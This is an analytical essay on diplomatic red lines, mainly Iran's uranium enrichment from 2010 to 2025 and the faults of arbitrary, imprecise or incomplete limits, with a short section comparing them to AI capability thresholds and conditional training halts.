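# Crossed red lines in diplomacy and arms control as precedents for AI triggers

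## What a red line is and the ways one can fail

In diplomacy, a red line is a limit that a government declares and warns it will penalize others for crossing. The limit may concern an act, such as using poison gas, or a capability, such as enriching uranium (raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need in high concentration). The phrase took on this meaning in the 1970s, though the practice is much older. It became familiar to the public in 2012, when US President Barack Obama warned Syria over chemical weapons and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a chart at the United Nations to mark how far Iran's enrichment could go.

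Governments have often drawn such lines and done little when someone crossed them. The best-known nuclear and chemical cases are Iran, Syria, Pakistan and North Korea. Nobody crossed some other lines, and governments enforced others. Most of the ideas for explaining the difference come from Cold War writing about threats.

### The parts of a red line

*Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, treats red lines as a form of coercive diplomacy, which uses threats to change what another government does. In their account, a sender tells a target which actions may bring punishment or some other response. Besides a forbidden act and a penalty, a red line needs somebody to judge that the act has happened and somebody to impose the penalty. Often one government does both, but not always. UN sanctions, for example, need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member,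 whatever the government that drew the line believes about the facts.

The remaining part is an assurance that compliance will spare the target. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that every coercive threat needs one, because the point of a threat is to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only a person who believes that stopping will keep them safe. In the case of surprise attack, Schelling argued, an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has a stronger incentive to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. An MIT thesis, *Stop or i'll shoot, comply and I won't* (2019), builds a theory of coercive bargains around such assurances, using records that include the archives of South Africa's apartheid-era government and of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects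 nuclear sites.

### Ultimatums, treaty limits and tripwires

An ultimatum is a demand with a deadline. In 1998, for example, Turkey demanded that Syria expel the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Robinson and colleagues count this demand as a red line too, of the kind that requires a change and so usually has a deadline. The more typical red line has no deadline. It lasts as long as the sender maintains it, and the target can comply by doing nothing.

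Unlike a treaty limit, a red line doesn't need the consent of the party it binds, and it may forbid something lawful. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons but, as Robinson and colleagues read it, lets them do everything short of that. A government that draws its red line earlier, for example at uranium enrichment, is therefore forbidding something the treaty allows. It can't take a breach to the International Court of Justice, which hears only legal disputes. Bombing an enrichment plant would probably be illegal, since international law permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Robinson and colleagues think that targets notice this and discount the threat. That seems right, although they concede that legal considerations don't always decide what governments do.

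A tripwire force is a small body of troops that an attacker cannot avoid hitting. The standard case is the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin, which Schelling put at 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 counting all the Allies. They had no hope of defeating the Soviet army around them. Their purpose, in Schelling's words, was that "they can die", in numbers that would force the United States into the war. When a red line is only verbal, the government can decide whether to act after it is crossed. Stationing troops in Berlin largely removed that choice in advance, which is why Schelling thought West Berlin one of the safest military outposts of modern times.

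The Western commitment to West Berlin covered an exact piece of ground with soldiers on it, but the commitment to the city as a whole was weaker because it was vague. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments chose to interpret that commitment as not requiring force. Schelling suspected that Soviet leaders had predicted this, because people who can choose between a lenient interpretation and a dangerous one tend to choose the lenient one. Western governments also never specified how they would respond to an attack on the garrison. They threatened a fight that might get out of hand, so an unspecified penalty can apparently still deter if nobody doubts that some response will follow.

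Tripwires have drawbacks too. NSI (2018) recommended them as often the best tool against a fait accompli, in which one side takes a gain and leaves the other to accept it or fight. The same slides warned that deploying the troops can itself be a provocation, that allied soldiers may not be enough, and that American ones may not be worth the risk. They also called a clear declared policy "no panacea". Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes a crisis as a challenger looking for gains it can take unilaterally while an adversary sets red lines to stop it. This differs from the usual view that states win crises by showing resolve and making credible threats.

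### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means persuading somebody not to start something. Schelling coined "compellence" for the harder job of making somebody act, which includes making them stop or undo what they have begun. The two differ in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road deters the next driver, who must choose whether to stop or crash. To compel the parked driver to move, the second driver has to speed towards the parked car so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a collision.

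Several troubles follow from having to move first:

- Compellence needs a deadline. With no deadline the target can always comply tomorrow, and with too short a one it can't comply at all.
- "Stop where you are" is clear, while "go back" raises the question of how far.
- The assurance is harder to believe. A deterrer who hasn't fired proves the promise daily, but someone who orders a retreat of one mile can't easily prove that a demand for a second mile won't follow.
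- Giving way is more visible. A state that never intended to attack and one that a threat scared off look the same from outside, whereas a state that dismantles something under pressure has plainly submitted.

Compellence often means inflicting a penalty until the target complies, so the punisher also has to bear the consequences of the action for as long as that takes. Nuclear Policy 101's teaching notes, *Deterrence* (2025), report the general view that compellence is substantially harder than deterrence.

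Red lines usually begin as deterrence and turn into compellence once somebody crosses them. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had warned against installing weapons in Cuba, the Soviet Union installed them anyway, and President John F. Kennedy then had to get them out. Schelling thought the naval quarantine of the island was clever because it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence. Once the ships were in place, the US Navy could wait, and Soviet leaders had about forty-eight hours to decide whether their freighters would turn around. Schelling thought it was lucky that such a move existed. He also noted that a threat against something already under way, such as an occupation or a blockade, is much like compellence from the start. This applies to a threat against a weapons programme that is already running.

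Robinson and colleagues point out that success is easier to recognise with compellence than with deterrence, since the target visibly does what the sender demanded. When a forbidden act never happens, the line may have prevented it, or the target may never have wanted to do it. Crossed lines are much better documented than lines that worked, so a list of famous cases will probably make red lines look less effective than they are.

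### Salami tactics and stopping points

A target that wants what lies beyond the line but not the penalty can cross it in small steps, none of which seems worth a quarrel. Schelling illustrated these salami tactics with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon the parents are shouting not to swim out of sight.

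The tactic works because some violations of any commitment are too small for anyone to act on. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered over the border, for example. A challenger can therefore probe with a small violation, call it an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise treat it as a precedent. The tactic can misfire, and Schelling's example is again Cuba, where Soviet leaders kept going further until the United States reacted. He suggested that a defender known for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to will face fewer probes.

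Some positions are easier to hold than others. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of a bargainer who has been demanding 60 percent. The bargainer can fall back to 50 and defend that position, but falling back to 49 suggests that further concessions will follow. Retreating troops who reach a river can expect both sides to see it as the place where they will fight. Such points differ in kind from those around them, and a person who holds one can answer a challenge with "If not here, where?" Likewise, more people manage to quit smoking than to keep to a small daily ration of cigarettes.

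In passages from *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling compares "no gas" with "some gas". A ban on all gas needs no explanation, but allowing some raises questions about how much, where and against whom, and each permitted use makes the next one easier. Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, where anyone who accepts ten has to explain why not eleven.

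Schelling argued that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons holds because everybody believes that everybody else sees a difference, and that years of non-use have strengthened this belief. He accepted that the smallest nuclear weapons overlap in power with the largest conventional ones. Even when a scale has no natural break, then, custom, a mediator or an agreement can make one point on it conspicuous enough to serve as a limit. Governments can also blur a line that already exists.

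### Four faults

The political scientists Daniel Altman and Nicholas Miller used these ideas in a theory of red lines against nuclear programmes. In their theory, a state that wants nuclear capability without the punishment looks for one of four weaknesses in the line. In an invented dispute that illustrates all four, a country that depends on a river threatens to cut off electricity to its upstream neighbour.

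- An arbitrary line lies at a point that nothing sets apart from the points beside it. The downstream country forbids its neighbour to take more than 31 percent of the water. The neighbour takes 32, and nobody can say why farms that survive at 31 percent would fail at 32.
- An unverifiable line is one whose crossing nobody can detect or show in time. The downstream country forbids pumping from the groundwater under the border. The pumps are in sheds, and the wells on its own side take six years to run dry.
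- An imprecise line has wording that leaves open what counts as crossing it. The downstream country forbids "excessive" use in the dry season. The neighbour doubles its irrigation and calls this normal for a drought.
- An incomplete line leaves another route to the same forbidden end. The downstream country forbids dams. The neighbour digs canals and carries off just as much water.

The faults come in degrees, and most real red lines have a little of each. Imprecision differs from secrecy, since a government can give an exact warning in private or a vague one in public.

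Fixing one weakness in a red line can create another, so whoever draws the line has to decide which weakness is more acceptable. "Do not build a bomb" prohibits something different in kind from civilian work, but the final work is hard to see. Brewer and Miller (2021) noted in *A Redline for Iran?* that Iran would probably need a year or two to turn bomb material into a warhead for a missile, and that inspectors do not track those activities. An earlier line, at some level of enrichment, is easier to measure. But Robinson and colleagues observe that a state can explain nearly everything before the last stages as civilian work, so an early line will sometimes catch a state that isn't seeking a weapon.

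### Who decides and who pays

Brewer and Miller restated the four faults in plain words for policymakers and added a different kind of test, that the line must be worth fighting for. A limit can be distinct, visible, exact and complete and still concern something the sender would never go to war over, and the target may well know this. Brewer and Miller went on to recommend drawing the line at 90 percent enrichment.

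Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, is more sceptical of the exercise. He argues that early efforts to prevent an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to put the line and too little on what Iran wanted, and that a preference for things one can count had distorted Cold War arguments about missiles in the same way. This is a fair objection because a badly drawn line may fail for reasons unrelated to its drafting, so finding one of the four faults in a failed line doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure.

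Besides the four faults, each case therefore raises the questions of who decides that the line was crossed and how the penalty would harm the state that imposes it. A judge who would rather not punish can ask for more evidence, or adopt the lenient reading as Western governments did over the Berlin Wall. Sanctions reduce the imposing state's trade if it trades with the target, and Robinson and colleagues point out that the usual targets are already under such heavy sanctions that little remains to add short of force. Military action risks a war. But doing nothing may also harm the government by making its other threats less credible and by damaging it politically at home, an effect scholars call audience costs.

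### AI triggers

An AI trigger is a finding about an AI model's abilities that, by prior commitment, halts or restricts the training of advanced AI. Setting one involves naming a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, deciding what test result will count as having it, and tying that result to a stated action. When a developer makes the promise about its own models, the level of ability is called a capability threshold. A conditional halt is an agreement to stop training if a named condition is met. These arrangements have the same parts as a red line, so they can have the same faults. For instance, a cut-off score may be arbitrary, or a limit on one training method may leave another open. They also raise the question of who judges the result and who pays for a halt, particularly where a developer tests its own model and would lose money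 by stopping. Because training is usually under way when the finding arrives, enforcing a trigger means stopping an activity already in progress, which in Schelling's terms is closer to compellence than to deterrence.

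## Lines drawn on a continuous scale, tested on Iran's enrichment

A government that wants to forbid some enrichment but not all of it has to pick a number on a scale from 0.7 percent to above 90. Iran moved up that scale in steps between 2010 and June 2025. Some of those steps broke a limit, but in most of those cases nobody had promised to use force at that limit. Commentators still often describe each step as another crossed red line.

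### What enrichment involves

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction on its own. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that about 5 percent suits today's reactors, while weapon designers prefer more than 90. A nuclear explosive becomes possible in theory at 20 percent, though it would need an impractically large mass of uranium. The IAEA also uses 20 percent as the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.

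Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium by removing some of the uranium-238. Centrifuges spin the uranium as a gas, the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, and each machine passes on gas that is a little richer in uranium-235. One machine achieves very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in chains.

*Bibi's Bomb* (2012), a post on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, illustrates enrichment with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of which are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves 7 in 140, or 5 percent. Removing another 105 leaves 7 in 35, or 20 percent. Removing only 27 more leaves 7 in 8, which is roughly weapons grade. By the same count, about 12 atoms remain at 60 percent, so going from there to weapons grade means removing about four more.

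### The separative-work calculation

The atom count ignores the uranium-235 that a plant loses in its waste, called the tails. Engineers measure the effort properly in separative work units (SWU), using a function of the uranium-235 fraction x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the total value of what comes out, product and tails together, minus the value of the feed that went in. Call the uranium-235 fractions p for the product, t for the tails and f for the feed. Then each kilogram of product needs F kilograms of feed and leaves W kilograms of tails:

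F = (p − t) / (f − t)

W = F − 1

SWU = V(p) + W × V(t) − F × V(f)

Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711 percent, leaves 0.3 percent in the tails and makes 1 kg at 90 percent. The feed, F, is 0.897 / 0.00411, or 218.2 kg, and the tails, W, are 217.2 kg. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

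The same formula gives the share of this work that a plant has finished at any lower enrichment level. Uranium enriched to 20 percent takes 38.3 SWU per kilogram to make, and a plant needs 4.55 kg of it to produce 1 kg enriched to 90 percent. Making those 4.55 kg therefore takes about 174 SWU, or 90 percent of the total work.

| Enrichment level | Material needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | SWU already spent | Share of the work done | SWU still to do |
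|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 percent (natural) | 218.2 kg | 0 | 0 | 193 |
| 3.67 percent | 26.6 kg | 124 | 64 percent | 69 |
| 20 percent | 4.55 kg | 174 | 90 percent | 18.5 |
| 60 percent | 1.50 kg | 188 | 98 percent | 4.5 |

Other assumptions change these figures slightly. Holdren, who assumes a goal of 93 percent enrichment, finds that 71 percent of the work is done when uranium reaches 5 percent enrichment and 97 percent when it reaches 60 percent.

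The percentage scale is a poor guide to how close a country is to a bomb. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67 percent looks like a small step but takes almost two-thirds of the enrichment effort needed for a bomb, while the much larger jump from 20 to 60 percent takes only about 7 percent of it. An AI threshold written as a test score could mislead in the same way, since a model scoring 60 percent doesn't necessarily have two-thirds of the ability of one scoring 90.

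The share of work done can also mislead if quantity is ignored. A gram of 60 percent uranium is 98 percent of the way to becoming about two-thirds of a gram of weapons-grade uranium, which is far too little for a bomb. Holdren estimates that an implosion weapon, the more efficient design, needs around 25 kg. Making that much takes about 4,800 SWU from natural uranium, 1,700 from a stock at 3.67 percent, 460 from one at 20 percent and 115 from one at 60 percent. The time this takes, called the breakout time, depends on the stock and on the number and quality of the centrifuges. A limit on purity alone does not fix the size of the stock, the number or quality of the centrifuges, or the breakout time.

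### Twenty percent in 2010

Iran announced on 7 February 2010 that it would enrich uranium to 20 percent. Two days later, with no IAEA inspectors present, it began in a chain of 164 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Begins Production of 20 Percent Enriched Uranium* (2010). The level was 19.75 percent, just below the IAEA's boundary for highly enriched uranium.

Iran said the enrichment was to fuel the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes. Crail's *Iran Raising Uranium-Enrichment Level* reported that the reactor was expected to run out of fuel later that year. Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, blamed foreign governments for the failure of a plan under which Russia and France would have helped supply the fuel. "We cannot leave hospitals and patients desperately waiting," he said in an interview carried by WBUR (2010). But according to PBS's *Iran Announces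 Plans to Increase Uranium Enrichment* (2010), Iran had seemed to support a swap of its uranium for finished fuel rods the previous October and had then backed away.

The limit in force was the UN Security Council's demand, first made in 2006, that Iran suspend all enrichment or face sanctions. Iran was already defying that demand by enriching to lower levels, and no government seems to have publicly threatened force over 20 percent in particular. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the White House at first doubted that Iran could reach that level and called the announcement "based on politics, not on physics". The IAEA confirmed within the month that Iran had reached it. American, Russian and French officials called for a tougher approach, and the Security Council added sanctions in June, which penalized Iran for the step but did not stop the enrichment.

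### Netanyahu's line of 2012

Netanyahu drew his red line at the UN on 27 September 2012, on a cartoon of a bomb marked at 70 and 90 percent. According to the Arms Control Wonk post, the marks were shares of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran's 5 percent material was about 70 percent of the way there, and its 20 percent material about 90 percent. Reading the 90 as an enrichment level would wrongly put the line at weapons-grade uranium. Netanyahu wanted Iran stopped before it had enough of the 20 percent material to make one bomb after further enrichment.

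Netanyahu's argument for drawing the line there, as transcribed in Mic's *Netanyahu Speech at UN General Assembly* (2012), was mostly about what outsiders could see. Enrichment needs thousands of centrifuges in large plants, but Iran could build a detonator in a workshop "the size of a classroom", and he didn't want to rely on intelligence agencies finding it. He accepted an earlier line to avoid one that couldn't be verified.

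Netanyahu was less clear about the penalty. He called the enrichment plants the only installations that "we can definitely see and credibly target", which implies bombing, but he never said that Israel would attack if Iran passed the mark. He said that red lines prevent wars and that Iran would back down. BICOM (2012), a British research group on Israel, read the speech as clarifying when he would take military action. The Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013) went further and attributed to him a statement that crossing the line would trigger an Israeli attack.

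He also gave no figure in kilograms. BICOM estimated that one bomb would take about 225 kg of 20 percent enriched material, the Arms Control Association 240 to 250 kg, and an Israeli journalist quoted on Arms Control Wonk 260 kg. The blog itself said Iran probably already had enough for a realistic first weapon.

Iran had about 90 kg in August 2012 and was making about 15 kg a month. At that rate it would have reached 225 kg in May 2013, which fits Netanyahu's forecast of "next spring, at most by next summer". Instead, Iran converted much of its output from gas to oxide powder, the form it needed for reactor fuel, while it kept enriching. The figures below come from the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2013), the Arms Control Association's May note, and *The August IAEA Report on Iran* (Davenport and Kimball, 2013).

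| Report | 20 percent material produced in total | Still held as gas |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg |
| August 2013 | 372 kg | 185.8 kg |

By February, Iran's total production had passed the highest estimate of the amount needed for a bomb, but the gas it could readily enrich further never reached the lowest estimate. Iran appears to have been careful to stay below the line. The Iran Times argued that Iran had taken the threat seriously while many analysts were still laughing at it.

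The timing makes this less certain. Arms Control Wonk noted that the stock had already shrunk slightly between May and August 2012, before the speech, because Iran was making oxide from it. Iran also had a use for the fuel and described the conversion as a confidence-building measure. Israel's threat in the speech may have affected how much Iran converted, but it can't have prompted the conversion, though earlier, vaguer Israeli warnings might have.

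It is also unclear how much the conversion achieved. In April 2013 a former Israeli intelligence official claimed that Iran could turn the oxide back into gas within days. Arms Control Wonk (2013) took this to imply that Iran had already crossed the line. Davenport and Kimball cited estimates of one to two weeks, with up to 60 percent of the material lost in the process, and thought that inspectors would probably notice. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Near 20 Percent Stock* (2014) put the time at "a matter of months" but found that Iran had enough oxide for a bomb. These differences are large for a line meant to leave time for a response.

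Meanwhile Iran expanded the parts of the programme that the line didn't cover. Between the May and August reports of 2013, its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent rose from 6,357 to 6,774 kg, and its number of advanced centrifuges installed but not yet started rose from 689 to 1,008. Lebovic later commented that a bigger stock of 20 percent uranium was no more of a proliferation threat than more centrifuges for low-enriched uranium, which could eventually fuel a large arsenal.

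Singh (2012) foresaw much of this in *Defining Our Red Lines*, two weeks after the speech. He wrote that Iran could slow down or speed up by converting material, or could improve its centrifuges while stockpiling low-enriched uranium. It could also enrich small batches to a higher level without ever holding enough 20 percent uranium for a bomb. An Iranian legislator had already talked about 60 percent uranium for submarines. Singh wanted several red lines, covering the level of enrichment, the stock, the centrifuges and the inspectors' access. Netanyahu's line was fairly easy to verify but incomplete.

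### The 2015 deal and its breakdown

Under an interim deal in November 2013, Iran stopped adding centrifuges and gave up its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent in return for modest sanctions relief. By July 2014 it had diluted or converted all 209.1 kg of the enriched gas it had held in January, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014).

Iran reached the full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. It also agreed to operate no more than roughly 5,000 older centrifuges for ten years and to accept extensive inspections.

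The limits worked together. By the calculation above, 300 kg at 3.67 percent yields at most about 11 kg at 90 percent, less than half of what Holdren allows for one implosion weapon. A purity limit without the stock limit would have let Iran accumulate feed for many bombs at 3.67 percent, with 64 percent of the enrichment work already done. The negotiators aimed for a breakout time of one year. Lebovic thought that asking for so much warning showed doubt about whether anyone would act on it, because the United States didn't need a year to move forces into position, and new sanctions would take longer than a year to work.

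If Iran violated the limits, the deal's members could start a procedure called snapback to bring back sanctions. The deal included no promise to use force. Iran had also accepted these limits in return for concessions, whereas it had never agreed to the Security Council's demand or to Netanyahu's line.

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement. The IAEA continued to verify and monitor Iran's commitments, and exactly a year later Iran began dropping them step by step, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In July 2019 Iran exceeded both the 300 kg cap and the 3.67 percent cap, enriching to about 4.5 percent. Iran argued that the deal could no longer be enforced because the United States had abandoned it.

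Iran's step from 3.67 to 4.5 percent enrichment shows how an arbitrary line fails. It took Iran from 64 to 69 percent of the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium, but made no new reactor or weapon possible. The breach of the 3.67 percent limit was easy to measure, but it would have been a poor reason to go to war.

The Trump administration had begun to set something closer to a red line. *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (Brewer and Nephew, 2019) reports its emerging position that any reduction in the one-year breakout time was unacceptable. John Bolton, the national security adviser, described any expansion of enrichment as a deliberate attempt to shorten that time. Brewer and Nephew couldn't tell how much shortening the administration would tolerate, how it would respond, or whether it would enforce the line. They thought Iran's actions so far warranted neither a red line nor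 a military response, and saw them as an attempt to gain leverage against sanctions. Breakout time is arguably a better measure than purity because it also accounts for stockpiled uranium and centrifuges, but experts dispute the estimates, and Iran could not use them to tell when it had gone too far.

Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021, under a law its parliament passed after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in November 2020. USIP's *Iran in 2022* describes the law as requiring faster enrichment and weaker monitoring if Iran did not receive the deal's economic benefits. Iran had therefore declared its own trigger, and it acted on it. In February it stopped implementing the deal altogether, including the additional inspection rules.

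### Sixty percent

On 11 April 2021 a blast cut the power at Natanz, one of Iran's enrichment plants, and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Iran suspected Israel and announced 60 percent enrichment within days. BBC's *Iran to enrich uranium to 60% after 'wicked' nuclear site attack* (2021) quotes President Hassan Rouhani presenting the move as an answer to "your wickedness" while insisting that the programme was "exclusively peaceful". Abbas Araghchi, then Iran's chief negotiator, said the uranium was for radioisotope drugs, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran steps up nuclear activity following attack on its Natanz facility*. Both explanations could be true, but the timing fits Rouhani's much better.

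*Iran Starts Enriching Uranium to 60%, Its Highest Level Ever* (Gambrell, 2021) reported that production began on 16 April at nine grams an hour and that the head of Iran's atomic agency expected the rate to fall to five. At five grams an hour, Iran would have needed ten months or more to make the 38 kg of 60 percent uranium from which it could produce 25 kg at 90 percent.

France, Germany and Britain expressed "grave concern" and saw no credible civilian need for uranium enriched to that level. In the same statement they rejected "all escalatory measures by any actor", which covered Israel as well as Iran. A White House spokesperson called the announcements provocative and said the goal was still diplomacy in Vienna, where talks on restoring the deal were under way. The International Crisis Group records both reactions.

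Enriching uranium to 60 percent plainly broke the deal's limit of 3.67 percent, but no government appears to have publicly threatened, before April 2021, to use force if Iran reached 60 percent. The deal's penalty was sanctions, and the United States, which had left the deal, had already reimposed most of them on its own. If Israel did sabotage Natanz, the most forceful act of that month came before Iran's move to 60 percent and helped cause it. It is therefore wrong to call 60 percent a crossed red line in the sense of an unfulfilled military threat.

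Netanyahu's 2012 mark is the better example of a failed red line. In January 2023 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that Iran had enough material for "several nuclear weapons, not one at this point", and recalled Netanyahu's drawing at the UN (Israel Hayom, 2023). Iran had passed the mark by any count of the kilograms, and Israel had not responded with an air attack. Netanyahu had been out of office from June 2021 until the end of 2022. The line did fail, but the example is somewhat unclear because the threat was implied, was more than eight years old, and concerned a stock that Iran had since eliminated and rebuilt.

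### Israel's private line

By then Israel was using a different line. In March 2023 a senior Israeli official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2023) that Israel had informed the United States and several European countries that enrichment above 60 percent could trigger a strike. This line did tie force to an enrichment level, but Israel said only that it could strike, and chose not to announce the line as a public red line. Israeli officials believed the message had reached Iran.

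The official said Israel had avoided naming 90 percent because Iran would then feel free to enrich and stockpile just below weapons grade. Yet in June another senior official told Israel Hayom (2023) that Iran knew "breaking out to 90%" would bring an Israeli strike, and that Western governments knew this was the threshold. Both statements may have been sincere, since a country that would strike at 61 percent would also strike at 90, but they let Iran choose which number to treat as the threshold.

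Inspectors had already found small amounts of uranium enriched to 84 percent at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. Israel decided these didn't count as crossing the line, because Iran hadn't accumulated any material at that level. This was reasonable, but it meant the line depended on an unstated quantity of uranium enriched above 60 percent.

Iran then built up a stockpile, as the official had feared it would under a 90 percent line, but at 60 percent enrichment. It had 87.5 kg of 60 percent uranium in February 2023 and 142.1 kg in May 2024. By 13 June 2025 the IAEA estimated 440.9 kg, about five times the February 2023 amount. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), written for an American institute that favours close military ties with Israel, calls this kind of buildup horizontal escalation. The paper argues that Iran could accumulate much more material at existing enrichment levels,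 which would cause "consternation", but could go very little higher without being attacked.

The accumulated stock mattered a great deal. Holdren calculates that 440 kg of uranium at 60 percent could be enriched to yield about 283 kg at 93 percent, enough for 11 to 14 weapons, using about 1,500 SWU. Iran's plants had an estimated capacity of at least 60,000 SWU a year, so in theory the work would have taken about nine days. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the realistic breakout time for a first weapon's worth at one or two weeks.

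On 31 May 2025, after the last IAEA report before the war, Netanyahu's office said that Iran's level of enrichment had "no civilian justification whatsoever" and urged the international community to act, according to Euronews (2025). On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it planned to install faster centrifuges at Fordow and open another enrichment plant at Isfahan. By then it was the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have made highly enriched uranium, but it still wasn't known to have stockpiled any above 60 percent. Israel attacked the next day, and Netanyahu cited alleged steps towards turning the uranium into a weapon, The Irish Times (2025) reported. If the private line came with an assurance that Iran would be safe below it, Israel broke that assurance.

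### "No weapon" or "no weapons capability"

The choice of number reflected a disagreement about what the number was supposed to prevent. Obama's declared line was that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu's was that it must not get the capability to make one. The political scientists Jacques Hymans and Gratias trace the difference to an assumption about testing. If an explosive test is technically unnecessary, then a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium is practically a bomb, and Netanyahu's line makes sense. If Iran would test before relying on an arsenal, the test is a later and much more visible event to watch for. They judge an untested Iranian arsenal very unlikely, so they find Obama's line easier to defend.

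Lebovic agrees that a nuclear test is hard to misread and that Iran, which tests its missiles repeatedly, would probably want the reassurance and publicity of one. But he thinks it is a serious objection that Iran could first produce and hide a large amount of material, as North Korea did, and test only when it had several devices or the means to make them. A government that waited for a test before acting would then face more targets, in places it might not know, and an opponent that might already be able to retaliate.

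The United States could wait longer than Israel, and this also affected where each drew its line. Israel lacked the American capacity to refuel bombers and penetrate deep bunkers, so the Iranian programme would move beyond Israel's reach earlier. Each government drew its line at the last point where it thought it could still enforce it. That point depends on the threatening state's own weapons, so it may not coincide with any visible change in the target's programme.

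Lebovic traces the choice of line to beliefs about Iran's motives. People who think Iran has little use for a bomb prefer distant or vague lines, and people who think it would use one aggressively want them close. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran, yet nobody threatens them. Lebovic adds that critics of the 2015 deal described Iran as so eager for a bomb that it would cheat at once but also patient enough to wait 15 years, claims that are hard to reconcile. Supporters thought Iran was dangerous enough to need strict limits, but it wasn't obvious why those limits could safely expire.

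Lebovic's argument is persuasive about why people disagree, but less useful to a government making a decision. Motives are hard to verify, and Lebovic himself cites the mistaken American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 as a warning against treating non-cooperation as evidence of guilt. The separative-work figures show how long other countries would have if Iran decided to build a bomb, though not whether it wants one. That matters most to those who are unsure about Iran's motives. His remark that an explicit line lets the target "snuggle up" to it has held up well, in 2013 and again after 2023.

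### The case for 90 percent

The 90 percent line that Brewer and Miller recommended in 2021 does well on several of their own tests. The level has a familiar name, weapons-grade, which gives it some of the conspicuousness that Schelling valued. Inspectors can measure enrichment at declared plants, but they cannot measure the later work on a warhead in the same way. Iran would find 90 percent harder to explain away than 20 percent, and a government would find it easier to justify to its own public a war over 90 percent than one over 4.5 percent.

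The main objection to a line at 90 percent is that little changes there, either in the enrichment work or in the physics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) stressed after the attacks began that uranium at 60 percent is usable in a weapon. According to Holdren, using it in place of the same mass of 90 percent uranium in a simple implosion design would cut the yield from 10–15 kilotons to 2.5–4 kilotons, which would still devastate a city centre. Using four times as much would restore the yield but make the bomb too heavy for a missile. Iran's stock would have been enough for four or five of these heavier bombs, which a line at 90 percent would not have covered.

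Noronha also objects that naming 90 percent as the line implicitly legitimises everything below it, and that it leaves hardly any margin for error because a country at 60 percent has so little left to do. He would keep the public warning firm but not too exact, and set precise internal lines to stop officials getting used to each new step. But an imprecise line encourages countries to test where it lies, and an internal one can't deter anybody who doesn't know about it.

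The value of the 90 percent line therefore depends on how much uranium Iran has already enriched to lower levels and how many centrifuges it has. When Brewer and Miller wrote, Iran had only just begun enriching to 60 percent, and would have needed considerably longer to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb than it did in June 2025. By then the time needed was so short that inspectors might have discovered the breach with only days left to respond. The IAEA had also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making after Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022, so nobody could rule out a plant that inspectors weren't visiting. A purity line can work if something else limits the stockpile and the centrifuges, as the 2015 deal did. Without those limits, the danger posed by crossing the 90 percent line changes from year to year.

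Zero is the only point on the enrichment scale that differs in kind from its neighbours. The 5 percent limit that the United States gave Pakistan in the 1980s, for example, allowed most of the work of reaching weapons grade. The Security Council demanded zero from Iran from 2006, but Iran was already enriching and would have had to stop, which it did not do. By February 2026 the strikes of the previous June had largely destroyed Iran's centrifuges and enrichment had ceased. The United States and Israel now said they would strike again if it resumed, according to Axios' *Trump's Iran options* (2026). This line at zero was openly backed by force, and for the first time Iran could comply with such a line simply by not restarting enrichment.

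## Unclear wording and an unstated penalty, tested on Syria's chemical weapons

Five weeks before Netanyahu drew his mark on a chart, Obama warned Syria about its chemical weapons without giving a numerical threshold or stating a penalty. The uprising against President Bashar al-Assad had by then become a civil war, and his government held a large stock of the weapons. A year later, the government killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin, and the United States did not strike in response. Commentators have treated Syria as the model of a failed red line ever since. But the threat did produce a disarmament deal, and the United States later struck Syria twice over other attacks, so the case allows a rough comparison between the deal and the strikes.

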